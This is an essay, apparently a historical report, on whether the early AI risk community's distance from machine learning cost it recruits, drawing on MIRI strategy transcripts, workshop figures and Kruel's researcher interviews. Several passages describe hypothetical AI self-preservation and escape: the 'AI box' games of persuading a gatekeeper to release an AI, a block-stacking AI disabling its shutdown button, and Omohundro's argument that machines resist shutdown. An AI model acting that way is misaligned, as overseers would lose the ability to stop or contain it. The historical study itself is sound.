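# Did the early AI risk community's distance from machine learning cost it recruits?

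## The two communities and the claim about recruitment

The early AI risk community was a loose group of philosophers, mathematicians, programmers and writers who argued, between about 2000 and 2015, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity. Most of them gathered around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University; and LessWrong, an internet forum about human reasoning and AI. They worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, and about what might happen if such a system improved itself.

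Few of them worked in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI where systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Yet most of the progress that later made the worry famous came from ML, and from about 2016 people with ML training did a growing share of the research on making AI safe. Would more of them have joined, or joined sooner, if the early community had approached them differently?

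### The early AI risk community

MIRI is the oldest of the three. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty and without a university degree, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are reliably good for people. From about 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into building communities concerned with clear thinking and with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. It made mathematical research its main work only in 2013.

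The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history by a former member, who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. He recalls that in the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and that they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. People there often talked about AI, but it was not yet a core part of the academic research. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and its AI chapter outgrew the rest. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

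LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI started in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays there on reasoning, morality and AI, and in February 2009 he used them to open LessWrong as a forum of his own. It soon had far more readers than there were people working on AI risk. The circle that met in person in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2009 had about twenty people. In 2013, 1,636 readers answered a survey of the site, and a quarter of them had found it through Yudkowsky's serial fan fiction about Harry Potter.

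Funding was private and scarce. The online *Timeline of AI safety* names the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn as key funders from 2000 to 2012, when the field had close ties with transhumanism, the movement for enhancing people through technology. Thiel first backed a MIRI fundraising drive in the winter of 2005–06, matching donations up to $100,000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. FHI raised more. Sandberg lists a little over £4 million for 2005 to 2016, about 60% of it from Oxford's Martin School, 20% from a reinsurance company that wanted advice on systemic risk, and 20% from private donors. His breakdown includes no funder of computer science.

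### What an outsider saw

A computer scientist who looked for this work around 2010 would have found very little that resembled a machine learning paper. There were book-length web documents such as *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the archives of a mailing list called SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), and thought experiments. In the best known of these, Bostrom's from 2003, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within its reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. There were also the "AI box" games, in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked inside a computer and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. In each of the first three games, between 2002 and 2005, he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out. He kept the transcripts private, so nobody else could examine how he had done it.

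Much of the technical discussion on LessWrong concerned decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Contributors were particularly interested in agents whose choices other agents can predict, or whose program other agents can read. MIRI's later research, known as agent foundations, put such questions into mathematical form.

Suppose an AI takes an action only after it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule. It cannot check all of the successor's future actions in advance, so it can approve the successor only if it accepts the general principle that whatever these axioms prove to be safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out. Under the theorem, if a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves "if statement P is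 provable here, then P is true", it also proves P itself. A system that proved this for every P would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So the AI can approve only a successor with weaker axioms than its own, which can in turn approve only one with weaker axioms still. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 MIRI paper.

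The problem is precise, and anyone who knows some logic can follow it. But it involves no data or training, and its agent is an ideal reasoner that nobody could build or run. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded MIRI, described the institute as a nonprofit working on computer science and mathematics. That is accurate if computer science includes the field's most theoretical work.

Publishing in different places also kept the two groups apart. FHI was productive by academic standards, with 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but when its members began to write about AI control in earnest, they sent the work to philosophy journals such as *Minds and Machines*. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the field spread its ideas, lists research papers as only one of four channels, alongside online community-building through forums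 and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the result as a separate intellectual ecosystem whose builders got rid of academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

The two communities were never completely separate. Sebastian Thrun and Rodney Brooks, both prominent roboticists, spoke at the Singularity Summit, the public conference that MIRI ran each year from 2006 to 2012. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first AI conference in January 2011. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at another Oxford meeting in 2013.

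### How machine learning researchers worked

In the same years, ML researchers judged new methods largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared data set with a task and a score. Researchers train a method on one part of the data, test it on another, and compare their score with everyone else's. In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto put the right label among its five best guesses for about 85% of the test images, while the runner-up managed about 74%. Within a few years most image recognition researchers had switched to deep learning (neural networks with many layers). They could run the method themselves, so they didn't need a long argument to persuade them.

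Machine learning researchers published mainly at conferences, above all NIPS (now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning, which had annual deadlines, page limits and anonymous reviewers. Doctoral students usually worked on topics that their supervisors knew how to supervise and that existing grants covered, and they needed several accepted papers to get their next job. For them, a question with no data set, no earlier result to beat and no reviewer who would recognise it was a poor use of a year, even if it was important. Established professors had more freedom, but they also had to help their students find jobs and renew their grants.

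| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the institute that later becomes MIRI |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford |
| 2006 | MIRI holds the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford; FHI starts Overcoming Bias |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky opens LessWrong |
| 2010 | Hassabis and colleagues found DeepMind |
| January 2011 | FHI holds its first conference devoted to AI |
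| Autumn 2012 | A deep neural network wins the ImageNet contest by a wide margin |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute takes the name MIRI; mathematical foundations become its main research that year |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which becomes a bestseller |
| 2015 | AI researchers and the early AI risk community meet at a conference in Puerto Rico; OpenAI starts in December |
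| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda for ML researchers, appears; Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area |

The complaint about recruitment combines two complaints that apply to different periods. One is about style, including the forum essays, the thought experiments and the talk of a coming Singularity, and can apply to the whole period. The other is about the choice of formal problems. Decision theory had a following on LessWrong from early on, but according to MIRI's own history, its concentration on foundational mathematics began in 2013. Someone who looked at this work in 2007 and turned away was therefore reacting to the essays or the ideas in them, and probably not to the mathematics.

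### The claim, link by link

Critics of the early community hold that its manner and its problems drove away the people best placed to help. As a claim about cause and effect this has four links:

1. ML researchers met the arguments.
2. The style of the arguments, or the community's choice of problems, put them off.
3. They would otherwise have joined, or joined earlier.
4. Their work would have mattered.

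The links in the claim have to hold for the same people. A researcher who had never heard of LessWrong was not repelled by it, but the community may still have lost a recruit through its distance from machine learning if he never heard the arguments because nobody brought them to the conferences he attended. If another researcher found the essays ridiculous but had no intention of leaving speech recognition for any cause, however well presented, the community did not lose a recruit by irritating him.

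The size of the loss depends heavily on the middle of the chain, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 2,000 ML researchers met the arguments before 2015, the community's manner or the problems it worked on put off a tenth of them, and one in twenty of those would otherwise have moved into safety research. The field would then have lost ten people, a large number when it had so few paid technical researchers. If both shares were half as large, the loss would be two or three people, and if both were twice as large, it would be forty. Delay also counts, because someone who arrived in 2016 but would otherwise have come in 2010 did six fewer years of safety work.

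### Other reasons to stay away

The same absence has at least five other possible explanations. The simplest is that AGI seemed remote. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early days most mainstream thinkers did not think AI was progressing very fast, and that the institute was unusual in taking the possibility of radical change seriously. An ML researcher who expected AGI in a century, if ever, had little reason to work on its dangers, no matter who described them.

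Researchers also had nothing to experiment on. Before deep learning took hold, an ML system did one narrow task, and they had no obvious way to make it show the behaviour the early community feared.

Working on AI risk was bad for an academic career. Even FHI, which existed to study such topics, faced this pressure, because outside faculty sat on its appointment panels and some of its hires had to produce work those academics could understand. Doctoral students in computer science departments had less protection than FHI's researchers.

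No one funded such work in ML laboratories. Donors at the time paid a few salaries in Berkeley and Oxford. Substantial grants began only in 2015, when FHI's researchers alone received $1.8 million from the first funding round of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

The last explanation is that researchers understood the arguments and rejected them on their merits. If so, a better style would have won over few of them, and the community would have needed better arguments or different evidence.

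These explanations are hard to separate. Sandberg writes that AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI members began to attend and publish at AI conferences partly in response. The practitioners may have been doubting the problems the community had chosen, which would support the critics. They may equally have meant that nobody yet knew how to do such science on the technology of the day. The community could also have partly reduced some of the obstacles. If its members had published at ML conferences in 2008, a student who cited them would have taken a smaller career risk. To that extent, the career risk was as much a result of the distance as an alternative explanation.

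### What each kind of evidence can test

Records from the time, such as MIRI's strategy conversations of 2013 and 2014, can show whom the community wanted to recruit before anyone knew how deep learning would turn out. Testimony from ML researchers who dismissed the arguments gives their stated reasons, which may differ from their actual reasons. Surveys can estimate how many researchers had encountered the arguments and how many accepted them, and a survey that gives different texts to different people can directly test the effect of style.

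The career histories of people who joined can show which books, people and papers reached them, but they have a serious selection effect because they leave out people who read a little of LessWrong and stopped. Research agendas written for ML readers can be used to test whether the problems could be restated in ML terms. Hiring by safety teams can be used to test whether ML researchers joined once there were salaries and colleagues, but a new team changes the money, the prestige and the problems all at once, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Publication counts can show when the field grew, but they are weak evidence of why.

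Historical comparison can test whether a friendlier approach was feasible before 2014 by examining what became of attempts in ML's own style. Insiders' retrospectives give the judgement of people who saw recruitment fail or succeed up close, but who by then knew the outcome and often had a reputation to defend.

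## MIRI's own discussions of whom to recruit, 2012 to 2014

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Most of the essay was about the institute's theories about AI, but Karnofsky also complained about its choice of audience. He wrote that the institute's claims had such enormous implications that it should have won more impressive endorsements if it argued them well. People had pointed him to Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he knew of no public statement in which either man agreed with the institute's specific views. After watching both speak at Singularity Summits, he suspected that they disagreed.

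GiveWell had already raised the matter in a February 2011 interview, which is on Open Philanthropy's website. The institute's representatives named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, neither of whom did AI research, as its two biggest endorsers. Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and hadn't found one.

Karnofsky also thought that the institute put little effort into engaging people who disagreed with it, and that it looked for people who shared its preconceptions when hiring and when deciding whose feedback to take seriously. Its staff wrote LessWrong posts and taught rationality, but he thought neither activity reached the people most likely to build AGI. His essay shows that a potential funder saw a recruitment problem in 2012. It is not evidence of what machine learning researchers thought, because he had no technical background and quoted none of them.

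Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded much of this in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser 2012). He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague. He also wrote that the subject reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion, that the pool of possible researchers was very small, and that the institute had acquired some bad reputation that a new organisation would not have. He proposed a division of labour in which FHI, as part of Oxford, could bring academic credibility, while the institute reached young mathematicians and computer scientists by unusual routes such as the Harry Potter fan fiction. But he also described FHI as a highly productive philosophy department, and neither organisation could approach machine learning researchers as colleagues.

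### Why MIRI turned to mathematicians

In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI. It made the decision after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, partly to help with recruitment. Research on how AI might develop had been unpopular with academics because it was speculative and relied on several disputed assumptions, such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. A mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a precisely stated problem, and might work on it whether or not they shared MIRI's worries.

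The mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers had already read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Muehlhauser told supporters about this in *Greetings from The Executive Director*. The example was encouraging, but it is thin evidence about recruitment, since a comment takes a mathematician an hour or so and MIRI needed people who would give it years.

MIRI took up formal mathematics, which its critics complained about, partly because it hoped to attract academics who had not been interested in its philosophy and forecasting. But the academics it had in mind worked in mathematics departments. MIRI ended the announcement by asking readers to put it in touch with any "smart, productive mathematicians" they knew who had a suitable background, and did not ask for people in machine learning.

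### The meeting of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about this strategy. He brought two friends from Stanford: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science who later led machine learning research at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI recorded much of the conversation, then edited and paraphrased the transcript for clarity, brevity and privacy. The 62-page transcript, which Open Philanthropy also hosts, is therefore a good guide to who held which position, but poor evidence of their exact words or of what went unsaid.

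The three visitors belonged to the effective altruism community, which tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. They already took risks from AI seriously enough to spend a day on them. Nobody in the room was an established machine learning researcher.

Karnofsky said MIRI could get more people working on the problem by interesting mathematicians or by trying to attract more academics in Steinhardt's field. He favoured the second. He thought the problem was far too hard for a small team personally trained by Yudkowsky and needed a large, decentralised field, something like string theory in physics. Steinhardt also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

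Yudkowsky's preference came partly from how he thought a safe AI would come about. He had little hope of giving safety results to somebody else's AGI project thirty years later, because he thought safety had to shape the design from the start. Muehlhauser expected that the easiest route to AGI was probably a clumsy assembly of machine learning and other narrow methods, and that a safe system would need a very different architecture. If they were right, machine learning researchers were experts in the kind of system MIRI hoped nobody would build. Yudkowsky was content for a Friendly AI to include ordinary statistical learning as a component, but he did not think this component would solve the hard part.

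Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed with much of this. Steinhardt argued that with enough technical work on safety, developers could add safety later. Both also found it implausible that a capable AI would pursue smiling faces instead of human happiness, one of Yudkowsky's standard examples. Their advice on recruitment therefore depended on a different forecast of the technology, and treating computer scientists more politely would not have resolved that disagreement.

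MIRI had another reason to be wary of a large open field. Muehlhauser said that someone could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build an unsafe AGI, so some of the work might have to stay private. Yudkowsky said he would be much more enthusiastic about Karnofsky's plan if he could imagine a world where everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that governments and scientists had cooperated on dangerous technologies before.

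They also disagreed, without offering any figures, about whether researchers could be persuaded. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser believed that most leading AI researchers would reject the "fragility of value", the idea that an AI which captured 90% of what people care about might still produce a nearly worthless future. Amodei thought the whole field would accept at least the abstract point that most possible AIs resemble the paperclip maker. Yudkowsky replied that during his recent visit to MIT, a researcher had asked him why anyone should want an AI's goals to stay fixed, and then made the familiar suggestion that humanity's artificial children would go their own way and make the galaxy wonderful. He also cited the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, which he thought had tried and failed to engage academics. Amodei thought Foresight's technical claims were wrong, which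 would make its failure a poor guide to MIRI's chances.

Yudkowsky's low opinion of outsiders came from seeing their work. People who proposed a design for a safe AI, he said, hardly ever attacked their own idea the way a computer security expert would. Karnofsky took this as a sign that they hadn't thought about the subject for long, and expected them to improve once the field had some standing. Steinhardt said that for at least the first hundred hours, MIRI should look at a newcomer's general abilities and ignore whether his proposals were any good. Judging newcomers by their proposals, he said, was like comparing Yudkowsky with a machine learning researcher by asking both to implement a learning algorithm. If MIRI did judge visitors by their early ideas, it would have turned away some able people who had started late, though the transcript names no one who left for this reason.

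### How far MIRI was from the field

The best-known exchange of the day was about neural networks. Yudkowsky recalled a time when, in his view, researchers had admired them because nobody understood them. Steinhardt said neural networks were still around. Yudkowsky asked whether they hadn't "lost", and Steinhardt replied that they were the hottest thing in the field. The Toronto network had won the ImageNet contest a year earlier.

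The disagreement was partly about terminology. Yudkowsky knew about deep belief networks, an early kind of deep learning, but considered them different from the older networks because he found them less mysterious. Steinhardt called them new branding for the same thing. Both then agreed that researchers now valued theoretical justification and liked to see what was going on inside their systems.

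In a more telling earlier exchange, Steinhardt described programs that watch an expert drive a vehicle and infer the driver's goals, such as that smooth road is good and slippery road is bad at speed. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Yudkowsky said he had not heard of it as a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Yet it bears directly on how a machine could learn what people want, a question central to his own work. Steinhardt readily admitted that it came nowhere near solving the general problem, because the programmers had told the system in advance which kinds of road there were. Still, regular contact with machine learning researchers would probably have brought the method to Yudkowsky's attention years earlier.

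Muehlhauser was puzzled by the suggestion that MIRI neglected academics. He said he saw engaging academia as a significant part of his job, and Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT. MIRI's publications partly support him. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers for academic journals, two of them already published, and four chapters in a peer-reviewed book on the Singularity. The journal papers dealt with embryo selection, the danger of a race to build AI, safety engineering for AGI and the case for Friendly AI, so a machine learning researcher would have had little professional reason to read any of them.

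By the end of this exchange the disagreement had narrowed considerably. Steinhardt suggested that the remaining difference was over mathematicians versus others. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt and the people he knew, and less with whichever academics happened to take an interest.

### How finished a problem has to be

Whichever audience MIRI chose, it also had to decide how much of a problem to solve before handing it over. Yudkowsky aimed to do 80% of the work himself and leave the last 20% to someone else, though he put his share nearer to half for the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an AI has in trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Amodei said this was the wrong aim. He argued that if MIRI explained in plain English what a problem was and why it mattered, people were clever enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky said this was possible, but that testing it would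 take resources and he did not expect Amodei to be right.

MIRI's published summary of the meeting puts Steinhardt on Amodei's side, but in the edited transcript his position is somewhere between Amodei's and Yudkowsky's. He expected Yudkowsky's method to attract more people, because when a problem is 70 or 80% solved, someone can do the easy remainder and get a paper with little effort. That fits the pressure on doctoral students to publish.

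This method was slow, however. Muehlhauser reports in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the paper on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of researchers' time, and at the end of 2013 MIRI employed one full-time researcher. At that rate, he could have prepared about six problems a year if he had done nothing else. MIRI then tried a quicker method, in which Yudkowsky sketched a problem in a Facebook group and a writer, Robby Bensinger, worked with others to turn it into LessWrong posts. This saved Yudkowsky time, but it put the results on a forum that few machine learning researchers read.

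Choosing problems because outsiders could work on them also risked misleading people about which dangers MIRI took seriously. Yudkowsky told the meeting that the Löbian obstacle might turn out not to be an obstacle to AI at all. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy" and gave people a way to start on the broader question of machines that reason about themselves. Steinhardt had heard him say something like this several times and still thought he meant it was a real but minor obstacle. If a sympathetic graduate student could misunderstand MIRI's best-known problem after several conversations, a stranger who came across the paper could easily have taken it for MIRI's considered view of what made AI dangerous and dismissed the whole enterprise as irrelevant.

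Near the end of the day the group more or less tried out Amodei's proposal. Yudkowsky asked, in ordinary words, for a description of an AI that can rewrite itself but keeps a working shutdown button. Steinhardt turned this into a question about programs by taking any algorithm and adding the condition that it must stop within the next thousand operations if a certain input ever becomes a one. Yudkowsky found that uninteresting because it constrained the machine and left out the agent. An AI whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible will stack fewer if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to build a new machine without the button, or to block the button with a hand. He wanted an AI that pursues its goal but has no reason to do such things.

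After several exchanges, Steinhardt said that he understood the problem, that its easy version should not take long, and that the hard version depended on other problems that should come first. So a capable computer scientist did come to understand the plain English statement, as Amodei had predicted. But it took a long conversation with Yudkowsky himself, and by the end Steinhardt did not think this was the right problem to work on.

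### What the workshops taught MIRI

In 2013, MIRI recruited mainly through research workshops. It held five that year, usually a week long, which opened with a day or two of tutorials on the research problems. Muehlhauser counted 35 participants in his review, excluding visitors who came only for the first day, and gave enough detail to show whom the strategy attracted.

| MIRI's 2013 workshops | Number |
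|---|---|
| Participants | 35 |
| Participants with a PhD | 15 |
| of these, in mathematics | 9 |
| in computer science | 4 |
| in cognitive science | 1 |
| jointly in philosophy and computer science | 1 |
| Participants on a university faculty (assistant professor or above) | 3 |

Between June and December, 227 people applied for a later workshop, excluding spam and applicants plainly incapable of mathematical research. MIRI judged 60 of them promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had had little or no previous contact with MIRI. MIRI also found two people through the workshops whom it expected to hire in 2014. This was a success for an organisation with one full-time researcher, and it is evidence that formal problems did not repel everyone.

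The results disappointed Muehlhauser in two other ways. The participants were almost all under thirty and had published little, and after they went home they did less independent work on Friendly AI than he had hoped. He had also learned that the most common objection among the leading researchers he approached was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they cared to make. So some of the people MIRI most wanted would have liked more mathematics. But MIRI had chosen to approach these people with mathematical problems, so their complaint is weak evidence about the views of machine learning researchers it never approached.

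Muehlhauser had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. Before Yudkowsky raised a similar question, computer scientists had studied "adjustable autonomy", in which a machine acts on its own only within limits that people can change. Economists and political theorists had written extensively about combining conflicting values by voting. Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI's research need not look alien to a university, and that its researchers could present it within mainstream fields.

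### The conversation of January 2014

Muehlhauser discussed these difficulties with Steinhardt again on 21 January 2014. MIRI published the discussion under the heading "summarized and paraphrased", so this text, too, is a more reliable record of the arguments than of the exact wording.

Muehlhauser thought "inferential distance" was a large part of what kept researchers away. On LessWrong, the term meant the number of reasoning steps between a listener and a conclusion. Steinhardt thought culture and communication were perhaps the bigger problem. To interest a computer scientist, he would use an argument that required no opinion about superintelligence. He would begin with the damage that badly engineered systems had already done, then argue that the field had to learn how to prevent unacceptable errors because autonomous software was spreading and people relied on it more and more.

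He offered himself as an example. He disagreed with the orthogonality thesis, which was among the first things he saw on MIRI's website, but he considered long-term AI safety very important. He also found much of Yudkowsky's writing neither clear nor concise. He said it had drawn many people to LessWrong but was better at winning converts to a particular view than at informing sceptical researchers, who did not necessarily want to be excited. This is direct testimony that the style put off at least one person with the right training, though not enough to stop him from advising MIRI.

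Some of Steinhardt's objections were about substance rather than style. When Muehlhauser wondered how to interest AI researchers in decision theory, Steinhardt said he didn't know how to convince them it was relevant, because he didn't think it was likely to be. He advised MIRI to identify the next core difficulty, preferably with a measure of progress, since people tend to work on what they can evaluate. He also wanted MIRI to treat the problem as a scale running from present software to much more complex systems, so that researchers could start at the easy end.

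Muehlhauser replied that the researchers he had talked to had rarely weighed the arguments and rejected them. One would tell him that human-level AI was 300 years away, but turn out to have read nothing about forecasting it. When Muehlhauser suggested measuring progress per hour of research instead of per calendar year, the researcher would say he had never thought about that. Steinhardt found this indifference reasonable, because the next problem in a researcher's field was the same whether AGI was 30 or 100 years off, and because predictions of distant events had a poor record. Both men may have been right, since researchers could have ignored the subject because it made no difference to their work. In that case, a better essay from MIRI would not have drawn their attention, but a problem close to their existing work might have.

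The two also compared their experiences with people who worked on MIRI's problems without sharing its purpose. Muehlhauser had learned from the workshops that someone who treated a question as a logic puzzle could work all day on material very close to MIRI's interests and produce nothing of value to it. Most of the new progress had come from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result. This was evidence against the April 2013 strategy, which had assumed mathematicians would be useful whether or not they cared about AI risk.

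Muehlhauser had already drafted an essay along the lines Steinhardt suggested, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people disliked it because they thought it would lead researchers to work on things that were barely valuable. Steinhardt thought this was less likely with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a stated requirement, because its connection with safety was easier to see. Muehlhauser accepted that most researchers would find the new framing more appealing, but he doubted that it would lead them to the problems Yudkowsky thought useful. Muehlhauser himself was willing to bet on a wider range of problems.

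By January 2014, MIRI's director had heard the main criticism in detail and agreed with much of it. MIRI knew that it might gain more researchers by asking for less agreement, but it feared that those researchers would do the wrong work. The two transcripts are strong evidence of that trade-off, but they contain no evidence that an appeal to machine learning researchers would have succeeded, because nobody in either conversation could point to a serious attempt. Steinhardt and Amodei were predicting how their colleagues would react, and Yudkowsky was generalising from the few machine learning researchers he had met.

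The advice MIRI received also differed from the research that later drew machine learning people into safety. When asked where he would direct talented researchers, Steinhardt put first turning vague wishes about a system's behaviour into exact specifications, and second finding more flexible ways to prove that a program meets them. He agreed that better tools for interpreting learned systems would help, but he thought that learning concepts, which most machine learning researchers worked on, was going well enough without MIRI. If MIRI had followed his advice completely, it would have moved first towards the people who verify software, and might still have had few contacts in deep learning. Even if it had turned to Steinhardt's field in early 2013, when it chose mathematics, and had succeeded at once, it would have been only about three years ahead of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which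 Amodei, Steinhardt and others published in 2016.

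## The reasons machine learning researchers gave for dismissing the arguments

MIRI's staff and their advisers mostly had to guess how AI researchers would respond to the case for Friendly AI. Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong reader who posted as XiXiDu, wrote to researchers and asked them. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates his interviews from 2011 to 2013, and LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 respondents. They include the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, the reinforcement learning specialist Michael Littman, the statistician Larry Wasserman, and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010. A few respondents worked in other fields, including Timothy Gowers, the mathematician who commented on MIRI's draft result.

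Kruel wrote in his email that he wanted to learn how academics saw AGI and its possible risks. He said he was not a journalist, had no formal academic ties, and was conducting an informal interview for "a community blog". In the latest set of questions, he first asked by what year respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He then asked how much harder it would be to build a substantially better one, and whether AI would ever far surpass human academics. He also asked how likely an AI of professional human ability was to rewrite itself into something vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. Finally, he asked how important it was to research the risks before trying to build such a system, and how likely the system was to cause human extinction within a century.

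In earlier versions of the questions, Kruel asked more bluntly how probable extinction from "badly done AI" was, and whether it was important to make AI "provably friendly to us and our values" before solving AGI. Some LessWrong readers worried about how the questions would affect recipients. Paul Christiano, who later led a safety team at OpenAI, feared that they would mainly make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about AI risk. Another reader pointed out that an unsolicited email might be a researcher's first contact with the subject. Someone who edited the interviews' page on LessWrong complained that Kruel had taken no care to avoid questions that invited disdain. Kruel replied there that the questions were neutral, and that he had twice asked the forum to refine them and changed them both times.

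### A count of the reasons

The count below covers twelve of the 36 respondents: Nils Nilsson, David Plaisted, Peter Bentley, Hector Levesque, Pei Wang, J. Storrs Hall, Paul Cohen, William Uther, Littman, Legg, Schmidhuber and Abram Demski. Nilsson, Legg and Demski wanted more work on the risks. The other nine gave at least one reason for thinking the danger was small, or that research on it could wait or would fail. Each of the nine counts once under every reason he gave.

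| Reason | Respondents, out of nine |
|---|---|
| AGI is far off, or present AI is too primitive to worry about | 6 |
| Other dangers are more pressing | 6 |
| A dangerous system would not arise, or people would keep control of it | 6 |
| Nobody can define the goal, reach it or study it yet | 5 |
| The danger belongs in films | 4 |
| Talk of the danger gets in the way of research | 1 |
| The people raising it, or their manner, are off-putting | 0 |

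Someone else could reasonably sort a few of these answers differently, so a difference of one or two isn't meaningful. Kruel also asked directly whether AI was a bigger risk than other risks, which inflates the second row. The nine were AI researchers of many kinds, of whom Littman and Schmidhuber are the most clearly machine learning researchers.

### Too far off, or too easy to control

Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, wished that the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. Plaisted, who taught computer science at the University of North Carolina, had long wondered about Kruel's questions and was surprised that more people didn't worry about them, but he didn't worry either because the problems of AI looked so difficult. Littman put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112, though he later told LessWrong readers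 that the first date was partly a joke. All six respondents who thought AGI was distant also thought other dangers were more serious, such as engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or environmental damage.

Yet the researchers who worried about AI did not always expect it sooner than those who didn't. Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, and Hall, who had written a book about machine ethics, saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2030, but both rejected Friendly AI as a goal. Legg saw an even chance by 2028 and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, chose 2050 and put the chance of extinction this century at only 0.01%, but he still wanted safety work to start at once and grow as AGI came closer. Some of the others might therefore have declined to work on AGI's dangers even if they had thought it was nearer.

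Many of the nine expected people to stay in control. Uther wrote in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* (2012) that researchers were building tools to carry out given tasks, with no motives of their own. He thought an off switch was easy to add, and that if someone did build a machine to wipe out humanity, everyone else would quickly destroy it. Hall trusted standard testing and quality assurance. Plaisted expected people to be worried enough about misuse to take precautions.

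The early community had a reply to the off-switch objection. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a machine the same reason to resist shutdown as Yudkowsky's block-stacking AI. A LessWrong commenter complained that, apart from Nilsson, the researchers in Kruel's second round didn't seem to know this argument. Kruel doubted that knowing it would have changed their minds. He found the paper unconvincing himself, because it assumed the kind of relentless goal-seeking machine whose behaviour it set out to predict.

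Some respondents did know the community. One told Kruel he was familiar with LessWrong, the institute's goals and Yudkowsky's role in both, and was surprised that none of the questions mentioned paperclips. Nilsson looked at the site and called its goals extremely important, but he suspected that such blogs mainly reached people who already agreed with them.

### No problem that anyone could work on

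The objections to Friendly AI as a research problem come closest to supporting the critics of the early community, because many of these objections were to the idea of proof. Wang compared the demand for a provably friendly AI to asking the Wright brothers to prove that aeroplanes were safe before they built one. He thought that an adaptive system's behaviour would depend heavily on its experience, so people would have to educate it to be friendly and could never prove that they had succeeded. Hall said the demand was like allowing no babies until someone could prove from a person's DNA that he would never commit a sin. Littman answered that even humans, after thousands of years of practice, weren't provably friendly to one another.

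Schmidhuber argued that once somebody published a workable recipe for a self-improving AI, many users would run it with different goals, and competition among the machines would determine which goals survived. Trying to ensure that only friendly machines existed therefore seemed doomed to him.

The community's phrase "provably friendly" made a bad first impression on several of these researchers. A reader told Kruel that academics would not know what it meant, and that he didn't know himself after reading a number of posts on LessWrong. Kruel then replaced the question containing the phrase with one about how important it was to research the risks. But nobody asked the same people both versions, so we can't tell from his interviews how many would have answered differently. Uther got the original wording and still thought the goal worthwhile for a small number of researchers.

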